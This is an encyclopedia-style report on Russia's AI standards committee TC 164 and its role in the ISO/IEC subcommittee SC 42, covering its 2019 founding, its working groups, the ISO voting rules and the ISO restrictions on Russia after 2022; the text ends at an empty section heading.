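# Russia's Technical Committee 164 and the ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence (SC 42)

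## How TC 164 was set up in 2019 to represent Russia in SC 42

Technical Committee 164 (TC 164) is Russia's national committee for artificial intelligence standards. Rosstandart, the federal standards agency, created it in July 2019. Its members prepare Russian AI standards and work out Russia's position in SC 42, the subcommittee that writes international AI standards.

### ISO, IEC, JTC 1 and SC 42

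The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most of the world's general technical standards, with the IEC covering electrical and electronic technology. Countries belong to each organisation through a single national body. In 1987 the two organisations set up their first joint committee, JTC 1, for information technology, according to a JTC 1 notice marking the committee's thirtieth anniversary. JTC 1 handles the information technology standards that apply across many fields, according to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), and divides the work among subcommittees.

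SC 42, the subcommittee for artificial intelligence, is tasked with leading JTC 1's own programme of AI standards and guiding other ISO and IEC committees whose standards deal with applications of AI, according to its page on the ISO website. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired it from the start, and his term runs until the end of 2027. Experts draft the texts in working groups, and the whole committee decides on new projects at plenary meetings, normally held twice a year.

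A country can join SC 42 as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to the work, or as an observing member (O-member), which receives the documents and may comment on them. SC 42 had 15 P-members and 2 O-members at its first meeting in April 2018. By January 2019, it had 22 P-members and 11 O-members.

Few standards agencies employ enough specialists to judge a draft on a subject like the robustness of neural networks, so they rely on mirror committees. A mirror committee is a national committee that follows one international committee, names the country's experts for it and prepares the country's comments and votes. ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, told prospective experts in *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018) that joining would give them early access to drafts, a chance to comment and vote, and a network of colleagues.

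In Russia the chain has three links below SC 42. An expert from a university or a company sits in one of TC 164's groups, the group agrees on a recommendation, and Rosstandart, as Russia's member of ISO, casts the vote. One case shows it at work. In October 2021 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a new project about the life cycle of data for AI. On 1 December TC 164's subcommittee on data met online, and its experts decided to recommend that Rosstandart vote for starting the work, as the Institute of the Information Society reported in *IIS leaders and employees participated in the meeting of the Data Subcommittee*. (The institute's chairman, Yuri Hohlov, heads that subcommittee, so this is an insider's account.)

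The experts judge a draft on national interests as well as technical merit. Moscow State University's big data centre set out the principles for Russian committees in a 2019 slide deck, *Инициативная группа по созданию Рабочей группы 2 «Большие данные»*. Committees are to protect national interests as far as possible and promote Russian standards as international ones. They are also to oppose any international standard whose requirements would contradict Russian standards for defence and security products.

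### The Vladivostok resolution

JTC 1 established SC 42 through Resolution 12, adopted at its plenary of 2–6 October 2017 in Vladivostok, which the Russian National Committee hosted. The resolution recommended four topics for the new subcommittee on artificial intelligence: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. The form that JTC 1's secretary sent for ratification, which IEC (2017) circulated to its management board, lists Russia among the eighteen national bodies that approved the resolution. The United States took the secretariat and the chair, while China offered to host the first meeting and expressed an interest in a vice-chair's post. The resolution assigns Russia no role in the subcommittee.

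The management boards of ISO and IEC still had to ratify the Vladivostok decision. ISO's board had excluded societal concerns from the programme. At SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, 87 delegates from 17 countries asked ISO to lift the exclusion, and the two boards completed the ratification afterwards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024).

Some countries began setting up their own committees almost at once. DIN, the German standards institute, scheduled the founding meeting of an AI committee for 23 January 2018 (*Save-The-Date am 23. Januar 2018 "Künstliche Intelligenz"*), and ANSI, its American counterpart, was recruiting for one that same month (*National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Russia took almost 22 months from the Vladivostok vote. China's dedicated mirror committee came later still, first meeting on 6 August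 2020, according to SESEC (2020), a European standards office in China. A Chinese expert had by then been leading a group in SC 42 for more than two years, so a country can evidently do serious work there before it has a dedicated committee.

### Who acted for Russia before July 2019

Russia was a participating member (P-member) of SC 42 before TC 164 existed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk in Geneva in January, Diab (2019) listed "Russian Federation (GOST R)" among the 22 participating members. Diab's second talk of that title (2019), in March, had the same entry. ISO lists Rosstandart as GOST R, so Rosstandart formally held the membership. It is not known which Russian committee prepared Russia's comments and votes in those months.

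The most likely candidate for the committee that served SC 42 before TC 164 was created is TC 194, which covers cyber-physical systems. It already had a working group on big data, a subject that SC 42 took over from another JTC 1 group in May 2018, and Russia's 2018 standards programme included a preliminary standard on big data terms under TC 194's number. Its chairman, Nikita Utkin, lectured on ISO's AI standards at a Moscow technical university in November 2019, as announced in Skoltech's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization* (2019). None of this proves that TC 194 served SC 42. The lecture came four months after TC 164's creation, and TC 194 could have worked on big data without being responsible for SC 42. TC 22, which covers information technology in general, is also possible.

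Someone in Russia seems to have been in touch with SC 42 before TC 164 existed. At its Dublin plenary in April 2019, three months before TC 164 was set up, SC 42 announced a tentative plan to meet in St. Petersburg two years later. That plan is hard to explain without an offer from the Russian side. The meeting was postponed to October 2021 and then moved online because of the pandemic.

### Order No. 1732 and the first meeting

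According to the Institute of the Information Society (2021), the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state investment company, initiated the creation of a separate committee with support from the Ministry of Industry and Trade and from Rosstandart. The organisers of the future big data group met at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow on 7 July 2019, before Rosstandart formally created the committee. Rosstandart did so on 25 July by issuing order No. 1732, "On the creation of the technical committee for standardization 'Artificial intelligence'". The committee first met on 6 August.

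TC 164's slides from that meeting, *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), summarise the order. Sergey Garbuk of the Higher School of Economics became chairman, RVC received the secretariat, and A. A. Lobunov of the Kurchatov Institute, a national research centre, became responsible secretary. The slides list participation in SC 42 with the right to vote and the functions of its "permanently operating national body". They also list coordination with nine other Russian committees, including TC 194, in fields such as cryptography, biometrics and health informatics.

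ISO uses "national body" to mean the member organisation, which for Russia is still Rosstandart. TC 164 does the ongoing work behind that membership. At a Moscow State University (2024) event, Andrei Ignatyev of the Higher School of Economics described the committee in nearly the same words as the 2019 slides. He added that Rosstandart and its Institute of Standardization guide and monitor it.

TC 164 also started with a pool of 52 experts for SC 42's projects. In his slides, Garbuk named three obstacles to the use of AI that better standards might remove: people did not trust the systems, the systems were hard to measure, and they fitted badly into existing infrastructure. The difficulty of measurement shaped the new committee most.

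### Five working groups on each side

By August 2019 SC 42 had five working groups and a joint one with SC 40, the subcommittee on IT governance. TC 164 also set up five working groups. The slides present the two sets side by side as mirroring each other, and show which Russian groups were assigned SC 42's documents.

| Group | SC 42 | TC 164 | SC 42 documents assigned to the Russian group |
|---|---|---|---|
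| 1 | Foundational standards | Foundational standards | Terminology; framework for machine learning |
| 2 | Big data | Big data | Vocabulary; reference architecture; management of analytics |
| 3 | Trustworthiness | Quality of AI systems | Bias; trustworthiness; robustness; ethics; risk management |
| 4 | Use cases and applications | Applied AI technologies | Use cases |
| 5 | Computational approaches and characteristics | AI technologies in education | Computational approaches; big data use cases |
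| Joint | Governance implications of AI (with SC 40) | None | None |

The first two rows match. The groups in the fourth row have similar names but did different work. SC 42's group was collecting examples of how people use AI, while the Russian group planned standards for measuring how well particular systems perform, such as speech recognition and software that looks for forbidden objects in airport X-ray images.

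The two groups in the fifth row cover different subjects. SC 42 had created its group on computational approaches only in April 2019, to study the methods inside AI systems and their properties. TC 164's fifth group covers education, and its tasks include standardising teaching materials for personalised courses and records of what students do online. Its stated tasks do not include surveying algorithms, but SC 42's report on computational approaches appears first in its list of documents, next to a specification for recording learning activity. The report was probably placed there because it had to be assigned to a Russian group and this one had the matching number.

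The slides list sixteen SC 42 documents, published or in progress, and fifteen of them appear under a Russian group. The exception is ISO/IEC 38507, on what AI means for the people who govern an organisation. TC 164's initial plan had no group for it, though Russian experts may still have followed it, perhaps through TC 22.

### Trustworthiness, quality and the human operator

In the third row, the Russian group took on the same subject as SC 42 under another name. SC 42 treated trustworthiness as a family of properties. In the January talk, Diab spoke of building trust through transparency, verifiability, explainability and controllability, and of making systems robust, secure and private.

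Garbuk began instead from ISO 9000, the ISO standards on quality management. The quality of an AI system, on this definition, is the degree to which its significant characteristics meet the requirements that a customer sets for a particular task. Garbuk then equated a quality system with a trusted one, and gave three conditions:

1. Functionality: on the given task the system performs above a set threshold, for example no worse than a qualified human operator.
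2. Safety: its operation creates no unacceptable threat to users, third parties or the environment.
3. Predictability: the first two conditions hold, with a stated probability, under all the conditions in which the system may operate.

Evaluators give the same test data to a qualified human operator and to the AI system, and measure how each performs. The operator's results set the threshold, and a system that meets it gets a certificate. Garbuk contrasted this with approaches that base trust mainly on how developers build a system, such as IBM's August 2018 proposal that suppliers publish a declaration of conformity for their AI products. A buyer using Garbuk's test would not need to understand how the system works internally.

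Using human performance as the threshold is attractive because a hospital already knows roughly what it expects of a radiologist, and can test whether a system is at least as good. But under Garbuk's classification, the method suits only systems that replace a person, where a competent operator exists and the data are mostly of a kind that human senses can take in. A second class covers systems that process data of very high dimension, or data that correspond to no human sense. People are poor at those tasks, so their results are not a useful threshold.

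The test also cannot establish the third condition, predictability under all operating conditions, because a good score is evidence only about conditions like those in the test set. A system could equal the operator's error rate and still fail on cases that no operator would get wrong. Robustness and explainability, the properties on SC 42's list, are partly attempts to deal with that problem. The Russian group kept SC 42's robustness report and planned its own standards on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system err. So the change of name put a measurable result on a specific task at the centre without removing the SC 42 agenda.

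That choice affects how a committee divides its work. Radiology, driving and airport screening need different test data and thresholds, and the experts who can set them work in different industries. The plan for 2021 in Garbuk's slides therefore added subcommittees for education, transport, medicine and security, whereas SC 42 organised its groups by general topic. Garbuk also pointed to the United States, where, according to his slides, sector standards compare AI technologies with one another and with a threshold that may include human ability.

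Work on this idea continued in 2022, when Russian organisations wrote 46 draft national standards with federal money. Of these, 22 were "qualimetric" standards (standards for measuring quality) with test data sets. Garbuk later presented a research report on managing the quality of AI systems at the Institute of Standardization.

### The committee since 2019

The big data group was the first to become a subcommittee. Rosstandart approved the change in August 2020, and the group took the shorter name "Data". SC 42 had widened its own second group from big data to data that April, so here the Russian side followed the international structure within months. The Russian group grew from 15 organisations and 32 experts at the start to 37 organisations and 77 experts by October 2020, according to Hohlov (2020), in *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы*.

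In other respects, TC 164's structure moved away from that of SC 42. On 3 March 2022, an extraordinary meeting of TC 164 discussed how to fit its structure to GOST R 1.1-2020, the Russian standard on technical committees, and decided to close the other four working groups, including the one on education. TC 164 now had subcommittees on health care, data and transport, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* (2022). Only the data subcommittee corresponds to a working group in SC 42. It is unclear from the account of the meeting who in TC 164 took over the drafts on terminology and trustworthiness.

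By March 2022 Olga Mironova had replaced Lobunov as responsible secretary. At the end of that year the committee had 63 member organisations, according to TC 164's annual report, cited in the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*. In December 2025 Garbuk, by then acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific information, was still chairman of TC 164 and also headed ITC 566, the interstate committee on AI, according to the Institute's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference*. Hohlov still headed the data subcommittee.

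Hohlov's slides of October 2020 still list RVC as the lead organisation, but it is not publicly clear whether RVC holds the secretariat today.

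## Russian experts, contributions and votes in SC 42's work

A national body can influence an SC 42 standard by proposing the project, naming experts to help write it, commenting on drafts and voting. Russia still had all these rights as a P-member in September 2022, but there is little public evidence of how it used them. No Russian appears in the available lists of SC 42's officers and editors, and no public ballot result shows how Russia voted in the committee.

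### From proposal to publication

On 29 October 2024 SC 42 asked its members to vote on a new project to write guidance on the risks of generative AI. The proposal form is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), document N 1950. The project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, is to become a Technical Specification, which committees can use when a subject is still developing.

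Any national body may propose a project, but SC 42 itself proposed this one. Working groups often start projects this way. At its Versailles plenary that month, SC 42 requested ballots on six other new projects, all on a working group's recommendation, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). It supported editors from China, India, Japan and South Korea for these projects. A country with active experts in the groups can therefore get a project started without a formal national proposal.

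The proposer also nominates a project leader. For TS 25568 this was Qing An, whose address on the form is at the Chinese company Alibaba. Members had until 22 January 2025 to vote and offer experts. They evidently accepted the project, because *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) refers to it as an approved work item. The target publication date on the form is 20 January 2027.

A full International Standard normally takes a longer route. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, had a German editor by September 2022 and had reached the enquiry stage by October 2024. ISO and IEC published it in May 2025. The table shows the stages of that route under the current joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026).

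| Stage | What a national body can do | What the project needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Propose the project; as a P-member, vote and offer experts, usually within 12 weeks | Approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting, with experts from at least five of those in favour |
| Working draft | Write and argue through its experts | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | Send written comments, usually within 8 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
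| Enquiry draft | Vote and comment within 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | Vote within 6 weeks | The same two conditions as for the enquiry draft |

Every national body may vote on enquiry and final drafts, even if it does not belong to the committee. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Instead of these two votes, a Technical Specification such as TS 25568 has a single eight-week ballot, in which two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it.

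Comments may affect a standard's content more than votes do. The committee must respond to every comment it receives, including those from O-members. Technical changes are no longer possible at the final draft stage, and the committee keeps any new comments for the next revision.

### What one vote can decide

Abstentions do not count in any of these ballots. A vote against counts only if the national body gives reasons, as a justification at the proposal stage and as technical comments at later stages.

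A P-member that fails to vote on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft can lose its status. The committee's secretariat reports the failure, and the chief executive's office sends a reminder. If the country doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it automatically becomes an O-member. It can return as a P-member after twelve months. A country can lose P-member status in the same way if it misses two successive committee meetings and has no experts in the technical work.

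Abstaining in a ballot counts as taking part, so a country could keep its P-membership by abstaining every time and sending someone to the meetings. P-membership is therefore weak evidence that a country is shaping the standards.

The following ballot on an enquiry draft is invented, but the committee's size is real: it had 49 P-members in September 2025. Of these, 24 vote in favour, 8 vote against, 16 abstain and 1 has yet to vote. Among the national bodies that are not P-members, 4 vote in favour and 1 votes against.

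| The last P-member's choice | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 25 of 33 (75.8%) | 9 of 38 (23.7%) | Approved |
| Abstention | 24 of 32 (75.0%) | 9 of 37 (24.3%) | Approved |
| Against, with technical comments | 24 of 33 (72.7%) | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | Not approved |
| Against, without technical comments | 24 of 32 (75.0%) | 9 of 37 (24.3%) | Approved |

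One country's vote can stop this draft only if nine others also vote against it. Even then the project may survive, because the chair can circulate a revised draft for another vote, return to the comment stage or turn the text into a Technical Specification. A country that votes against the draft mostly gains time and a stronger position for its comments.

A single vote also counts for less now that SC 42 has grown. The committee had 31 P-members in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. If all of them voted and nobody else did, eight votes against could block a draft. With 49 P-members, it takes thirteen.

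### The Russian experts

The 52 experts whom TC 164 presented in August 2019 came from companies, universities, research and design institutes, non-profit organisations and federal agencies, and some were independent. An expert can join an SC 42 working group only if their national body appoints them, and it is not publicly known how many of the 52 were appointed by Rosstandart, Russia's national body. SC 42's 2025 plan lists more than 800 experts across the committee, without a breakdown by country.

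Russian accounts show experts following SC 42's work closely. The Institute of the Information Society's *IIS representatives spoke at a meeting of the expert council* reports that in October 2021 Yuri Hohlov, of TC 164's data subcommittee, described SC 42's plans for standards on data quality and the data life cycle to a council advising a Russian state agency. He also gave a commercial reason for writing standards: a company that patents a technology and gets it into a standard can make everyone who follows the standard pay for it. The Directives limit this advantage by normally requiring the patent holder to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The account of his talk mentions no Russian contribution to the SC 42 texts.

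According to the Institute of the Information Society, Andrey Khramtsovsky, an expert in the same subcommittee, reported to a TC 164 seminar in June 2024 on the progress of ISO/IEC 5259-1, which covers data quality terminology. That standard had a South Korean editor. Khramtsovsky could have followed the project through the drafts that every member receives, and nothing in the institute's account suggests that he helped write the standard.

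### The plenary planned for Russia

TC 164's slides from August 2019 list SC 42's meetings under the heading "Meeting of the subcommittee SC 42 in Russia". The last entry is April 2021, the date of the tentative St. Petersburg plenary, but it has three question marks instead of a venue, so the Russian side probably did not yet have a firm agreement. The text of an invitation is not public.

The meeting never took place in Russia. SC 42 resumed in-person meetings with the eleventh plenary and met in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. According to the 2025 plan, the committee had rechecked its pre-pandemic hosting commitments and adjusted the schedule. The plan does not name the affected hosts, so it is unclear whether SC 42 dropped St. Petersburg then or earlier.

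### Officers, editors and use cases

A convenor runs each working group, and an editor updates each project's text as the group instructs. Both must set aside their national positions. Neither post carries an extra vote, but both give the holder a central role in drafting.

The convenors listed on TC 164's 2019 slides came from Canada, China, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the United States. SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (JTC 1 document N 15992) listed editors from 13 countries for 29 projects, but none from Russia. SC 42 reappointed editors for 27 projects in Versailles in October 2024, and none were Russian. The September 2025 plan (N 17692) lists no Russian officers either.

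Since the proposer nominates the project leader, a successful Russian proposal would probably have put a Russian name in one of these lists. The lists do not rule out a failed proposal, or a Russian who held a post only between the dates of two lists. Still, SC 42 seems to have had no Russian-led work that the later suspension of such work could have affected.

ISO/IEC TR 24030, a collection of AI use cases, is the most likely place to find a Russian contribution, because contributing a single example is much easier than leading a project. A draft of 9 December 2019, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2019), is public because an International Telecommunication Union group on AI in health shared it. The draft (WG 4 N 238) contains at least 100 cases. Its contents list gives their titles but not their countries of origin, and a Russian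 contribution remains unconfirmed.

In spring 2026 ISO/TC 154, the committee for documents and data in commerce and administration, chose Kirill Tulenev and Jasmine Jaeyong Chang as its liaison representatives to SC 42. Rosstandart and the South Korean standards body had nominated the candidates, according to ISO/TC 154's *Appointment of the liaison representatives from TC 154* (2026). The names suggest that Tulenev was the Russian candidate, but the resolution does not match candidates to countries. As a liaison representative, he speaks for TC 154 rather than for Russia.

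Abstentions do not count, so a decision can pass with little support. In the ballot that ended on 2 April 2026, seven P-members approved the appointments, twelve abstained and none objected.

### Votes and comments

In December 2021, the data subcommittee recommended supporting the project on the life cycle of data. This is the closest thing to a public Russian vote in SC 42. Rosstandart probably followed the recommendation, but its vote is not public. Russia's approval of the Vladivostok resolution is on record, but that vote took place in JTC 1.

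The Versailles resolutions (N 1939) are a rare record of national positions because they name the countries that objected or abstained. On a proposed standard for describing machine learning models, for example, the United Kingdom and the United States objected and seven countries abstained. None of the 34 resolutions mentions Russia. According to the document, resolutions passed unanimously unless otherwise noted, so if a Russian delegation was voting, it supported all of them. But there is no attendance list, so Russia may not have been there.

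The record is thin mainly because SC 42's working documents can be read only with an ISO user account and, under the Directives, ballot reports and comments go to the national bodies, not to the public. Some papers become available because a member posts them. India's standards body, for example, has the Versailles resolutions and the proposal for TS 25568 on its website.

The lack of Russian names is therefore stronger evidence that Russians held no offices than that Russia cast no votes or sent no comments. SC 42 has published lists of its officers, so a Russian convenor would be easy to notice. Russia could have voted in every ballot and sent hundreds of comments without any of it appearing in public records.

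### Russia's membership status

The latest available dated list of SC 42's members by country is in the plan of 26 September 2022, seven months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It includes Rosstandart among 35 P-members and lists Ukraine as an O-member. ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, confirmed in a letter that technical work with Russians present was still possible in ISO.

Later plans give only membership totals. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 45 P-members and 25 O-members, and the 2025 plan lists 49 and 26. Both refer readers to ISO's website for the countries.

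The other evidence is indirect. In March 2024, slides at Moscow State University (2024) still described TC 164 as SC 42's mirror committee. This suggests that Russia had not left SC 42, but the slides did not specify whether it was a P-member or an O-member. Rosstandart's nomination in TC 154 shows that it was still active in ISO in 2026, but countries hold a separate membership in each committee. Russia was a P-member of SC 42 in September 2022, but its current status is unconfirmed.

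## What changed for Russia in ISO and IEC after February 2022

Russia remained a member of ISO and IEC after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its experts could still take part in technical work, and Rosstandart could still vote. But ISO and IEC restricted what Russians in leadership posts could do, and the European standards bodies suspended cooperation altogether. The direct effect on SC 42 was small, because no Russian is known to have held a post there.

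### The decisions of March 2022

The European bodies acted first. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, had a cooperation agreement with Rosstandart, which belongs to neither. Their joint Presidential Committee began a vote by correspondence on 2 March, and by the next day the members had unanimously put the agreement on hold, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Result of the Vote* (2022). They also suspended their agreements with the Belarusian standards body, as well as two pilot projects, on lifts and lighting, with the Euro-Asian Interstate Council (EASC), the regional standards body of post-Soviet states.

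Cinzia Missiroli, a director at CEN and CENELEC, then told technical committee officers that experts from the suspended organisations were losing all access to documents and working tools. The officers also had to exclude any Russians or Belarusians who took part informally. EASC's twelve members include Ukraine as well as Russia, so Missiroli clarified that experts from Ukraine and five other EASC countries could continue. None of this affected ISO or IEC, where Russia is a member in its own right.

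*Message from the ISO Secretary-General* (Mujica, 2022) announced on 8 March that ISO, with the Russian member's agreement, had postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership until further notice. The decision did not affect Russia's membership, its votes or its experts' participation in meetings led by others.

According to the IEC, its secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, told members that the Russian National Committee had agreed to suspend the committee activities it led. As worded, this went further than ISO's decision, since "activities" could include drafting and ballots as well as meetings. Metzger also passed on a recommendation that the IEC Board hold a special meeting about the war. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. None of the ten decisions from the Board's June meeting, as listed by the IEC (2022), concerns Russia.

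In a second letter, dated 22 March, Mujica (2022) clarified the position of ordinary participants. ISO would stay open to technical experts, and each country or region would have to assess what its own sanctions required. ANSI had advised Americans. European Commission officials had informally indicated that ISO meetings could count as "multilateral or regional meetings", which Europeans could attend with Russians present, but the Commission had not yet given a final answer.

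Governments took a harder line in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). *US, EU prevent Russians from heading ITU sub-committees on international standards* (Newman, 2022) reported that the EU's digital chief, Margrethe Vestager, said on the same day that the United States and the EU had worked together to keep Russians from leading ITU subcommittees. The ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are states, whereas ISO's members are standards bodies.

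### What a Russian chair could still do

The restrictions on Russian leaders were narrower than the March letters suggest. Atsuko Saruhashi of Japan's economy ministry sat on ISO's Technical Management Board, which supervises the committees and assigns their secretariats. Her July 2022 report, *第84回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Saruhashi, 2022), sets out the rules. A committee under Russian leadership could still circulate ballots, submit drafts to ISO and take decisions in writing. Only its meetings were restricted, and the restrictions depended on which post the Russian leader held.

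| Post held by a Russian | Meetings | How work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Committee manager | Postponed | The committee takes important decisions by written ballot; working groups under other leaders meet as usual |
| Chair, with a Russian committee manager | Postponed | The committee takes important decisions by written ballot |
| Chair, with a manager from another country | Possible | Participants elect a chair for the session; failing that, ISO staff may run it |
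| Convenor of a working group | Postponed, unless a project would miss its deadline | The parent committee's chair, if not Russian, or someone chosen by the group's experts leads the meeting; failing that, ISO staff may run it |

A Russian convenor therefore kept the post and could still manage documents, but someone else might lead the meetings. The IEC instead used substitutes for Russian leaders.

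The limits also made it harder for Russia to gain new posts. In 2022 the Dutch standards body gave up the secretariat of ISO/TC 158, the committee on gas analysis, and China and Russia offered to take over. The secretariat must organise meetings, and some members of the board objected that Russia could not do the job while its meetings were on hold. The board put off the decision. At the next discussion some still thought it wrong to appoint anyone in the circumstances, while others argued that a neutral organisation should judge the candidates on technical grounds alone. The board also heard that Russia had agreed the arrangements with both secretariats and that they had caused no serious delay to standards. It gave the secretariat to China, though Saruhashi does not report that the war decided the choice.

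It is not known whether ISO has lifted the limits. Saruhashi reported that they were unchanged in October 2022 (*第85回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*, 2022) and in July 2023 (*第87回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*, 2023). The 2023 report is the latest dated confirmation that they were in force.

By then Russia had also left the board. Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, had attended its meetings online in mid-2022 and in person in Abu Dhabi that September. The 2023 report lists the same fifteen countries as before, except that South Korea has replaced Russia. Saruhashi gives no reason for the change, which could have been the ordinary end of a term. Ohde's list of members from July 2026, in *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (2026), still includes no Russian.

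### Why ANSI's guidance matters for SC 42

ANSI issued its guidance on working with Russians on 8 March 2022, the day of Mujica's first letter. ANSI runs the secretariats of SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1, so its staff circulate drafts to the national bodies and collect their votes. If American law had prohibited its staff from doing this for Russia, ANSI could not have kept running a committee in which Russia was a full member.

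According to the guidance, Americans could keep taking part alongside Russians if the process was open and aimed at publication, and if nobody shared proprietary or export-controlled information. Separate limits applied to people and organisations on the US sanctions list.

SC 42 meets the first condition reasonably well. "Open" presumably refers to who may take part and to the finished standards. Any national body can join, and ISO and IEC publish the finished standards, though the public cannot read the drafts.

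The legal reasoning predates the war. In 2012, the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) told ANSI that standards work fell under an exemption for "informational materials", or under a general licence for collaboration on written publications. It confirmed this for Sudan in 2016, according to ANSI's *OFAC Further Clarifies Its 2012 Guidance on US Participation* (2016). The office recognised that members in embargoed countries contribute to ISO and IEC standards and adopt them at home.

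The question had first come up in 2011, mainly in oil and gas committees, according to ISO's *Summary* of sanctions law issues. ISO hired a law firm, and CEN asked the European Commission about EU sanctions. ISO concluded that taking part in standards development complied with American and EU sanctions, but it left participants to decide for themselves. Because these answers concerned earlier sanctions, they made ANSI's position in 2022 plausible but did not settle how the new measures against Russia applied.

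The ban on proprietary and controlled information is harder to follow in a working group on AI. An American engineer can propose wording for a robustness test but may not be free to defend it with unpublished details of an employer's model. In September 2022 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on releasing certain technologies in standards work. In *New Commerce Rule Supports U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards Setting* (2022), ANSI welcomed the rule for clarifying and expanding what American companies could do. The rule favoured participation, although a general rule on standards work does not by itself remove export controls on Russia.

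The sanctions list affects particular experts, not the whole Russian delegation. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which brings together the bodies that accredit certifiers, made the same distinction in May 2022. Its *Additional statement regarding sanctions relating to the situation in Ukraine* (2022) let participants from any country attend IAF meetings, except entities under sanctions. Rosstandart might be free to vote in SC 42 while sanctions barred Americans from dealing with an expert's employer. The sanctions status of TC 164's individual members is unconfirmed.

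Europeans had less formal guidance. On 18 March DIN (2022), the German standards institute, passed on the Commission's informal view but said that it could not give legal advice. DIN had also stopped selling and licensing standards to Russia because of EU sanctions. A German expert could therefore discuss a draft with a Russian colleague, but DIN could not sell the finished standard to that colleague's employer in Russia. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission later gave a formal ruling or whether the United Kingdom adopted its own rules on standards work.

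### The case for neutrality and the case for suspension

ISO and the IEC both defended their course by appealing to neutrality. Mujica described ISO as an open platform for experts, wrote that it wanted to hear "all voices" in its technical community, and called collaboration across borders "a driver for peace". Metzger likewise wrote of a framework in which people of all nationalities could cooperate. The argument also has a practical side, since companies use international standards to sell the same product in many countries, and a country shut out of drafting them has less reason to adopt them.

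Missiroli presented the European suspension as in line with measures the European Council approved on 28 February and 2 March. DIN condemned the invasion as a violation of international law and cited it as the reason for suspending cooperation. The trade magazine Pump Industry reported that Karen Batt of Standards Australia also wanted ISO and the IEC to take a stronger position. But her organisation continued to support Australians who worked in the two bodies, and said it would respect the decision of anyone who refused to work with Russian institutions. Batt sat on ISO's Technical Management Board with Shalaev in 2022.

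CEN and CENELEC also had a different relationship with Russia than ISO did. They had an agreement with an outside partner and could suspend it within a day. ISO would have had to act against one of its own members, and the Soviet Union had helped found the organisation. DIN supported the European suspension but still treated ISO meetings with Russians as permissible.

Ukraine's position on Russia's place in ISO is less clear. ISO and the European bodies both offered support to Ukraine's standards organisation. By October 2022, Ukraine's economy ministry had suspended participation in the bodies of COOMET, a regional organisation for metrology (the science of measurement), and announced that it wanted full membership of EURAMET, the European counterpart (COOMET, 2022). This shows that Ukraine was willing to stop working in a technical body that included Russia, but in that case it had another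 regional organisation to join, and there is no such alternative to ISO.

Rosstandart agreed with the neutrality argument. At ISO's General Assembly in September 2022, Shalaev said that international standardisation operated independently of politics (Russian Standardization Institute, 2022). His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 principles from Moscow State University, under which Russian committees were to protect national interests. ISO had also responded to the war by postponing the meetings that Russians led. Shalaev's statement is true in a narrower sense, because Russia's right to vote and send experts did not depend on its government's actions in Ukraine.

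### Russian participation since 2022

Shalaev, who led the Russian delegation to the General Assembly in Abu Dhabi, said that Russia had full access to ISO and IEC standards, that its experts could take part in drafting online, and that it kept its rights to chairs and secretariats. He added that ISO and the IEC had adopted four standards developed on Russia's initiative in 2021, the most in any year since the Soviet period, and that the number of Russian-initiated drafts was still growing.

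His claim about chairs and secretariats is accurate but incomplete. Russians could keep these posts, but Saruhashi's report the following month shows that the restrictions on their meetings were still in force. ISO's Council met during the same week and did not change the restrictions, since none of the thirteen resolutions in its *List of resolutions adopted during the 119th Council meeting* (2022) concerns Russia.

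JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, met in São Paulo on 4–8 May 2026. The meeting page lists the Russian Federation among 25 P-members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). This is probably an attendance list, although the page does not label it as one. It names only one O-member, Peru, and a full membership list for JTC 1 should contain many more, given that SC 42 alone had 26 in 2025. The page does not show who represented Russia, whether they attended in person or what they did there.

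Kirill Tulenev's appointment as a liaison representative to SC 42 is better documented. According to ISO/TC 154, the same ballot in spring 2026 also made him the only representative to SC 40 and ISO/PC 245. If Tulenev was the Russian nominee, as seems likely, a Russian candidate received three appointments with no votes against. A liaison representative carries information between committees and does not chair them, so the appointments do not show that ISO had lifted the limits on Russian leaders.

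### EASC, BRICS and a proposal on metrology

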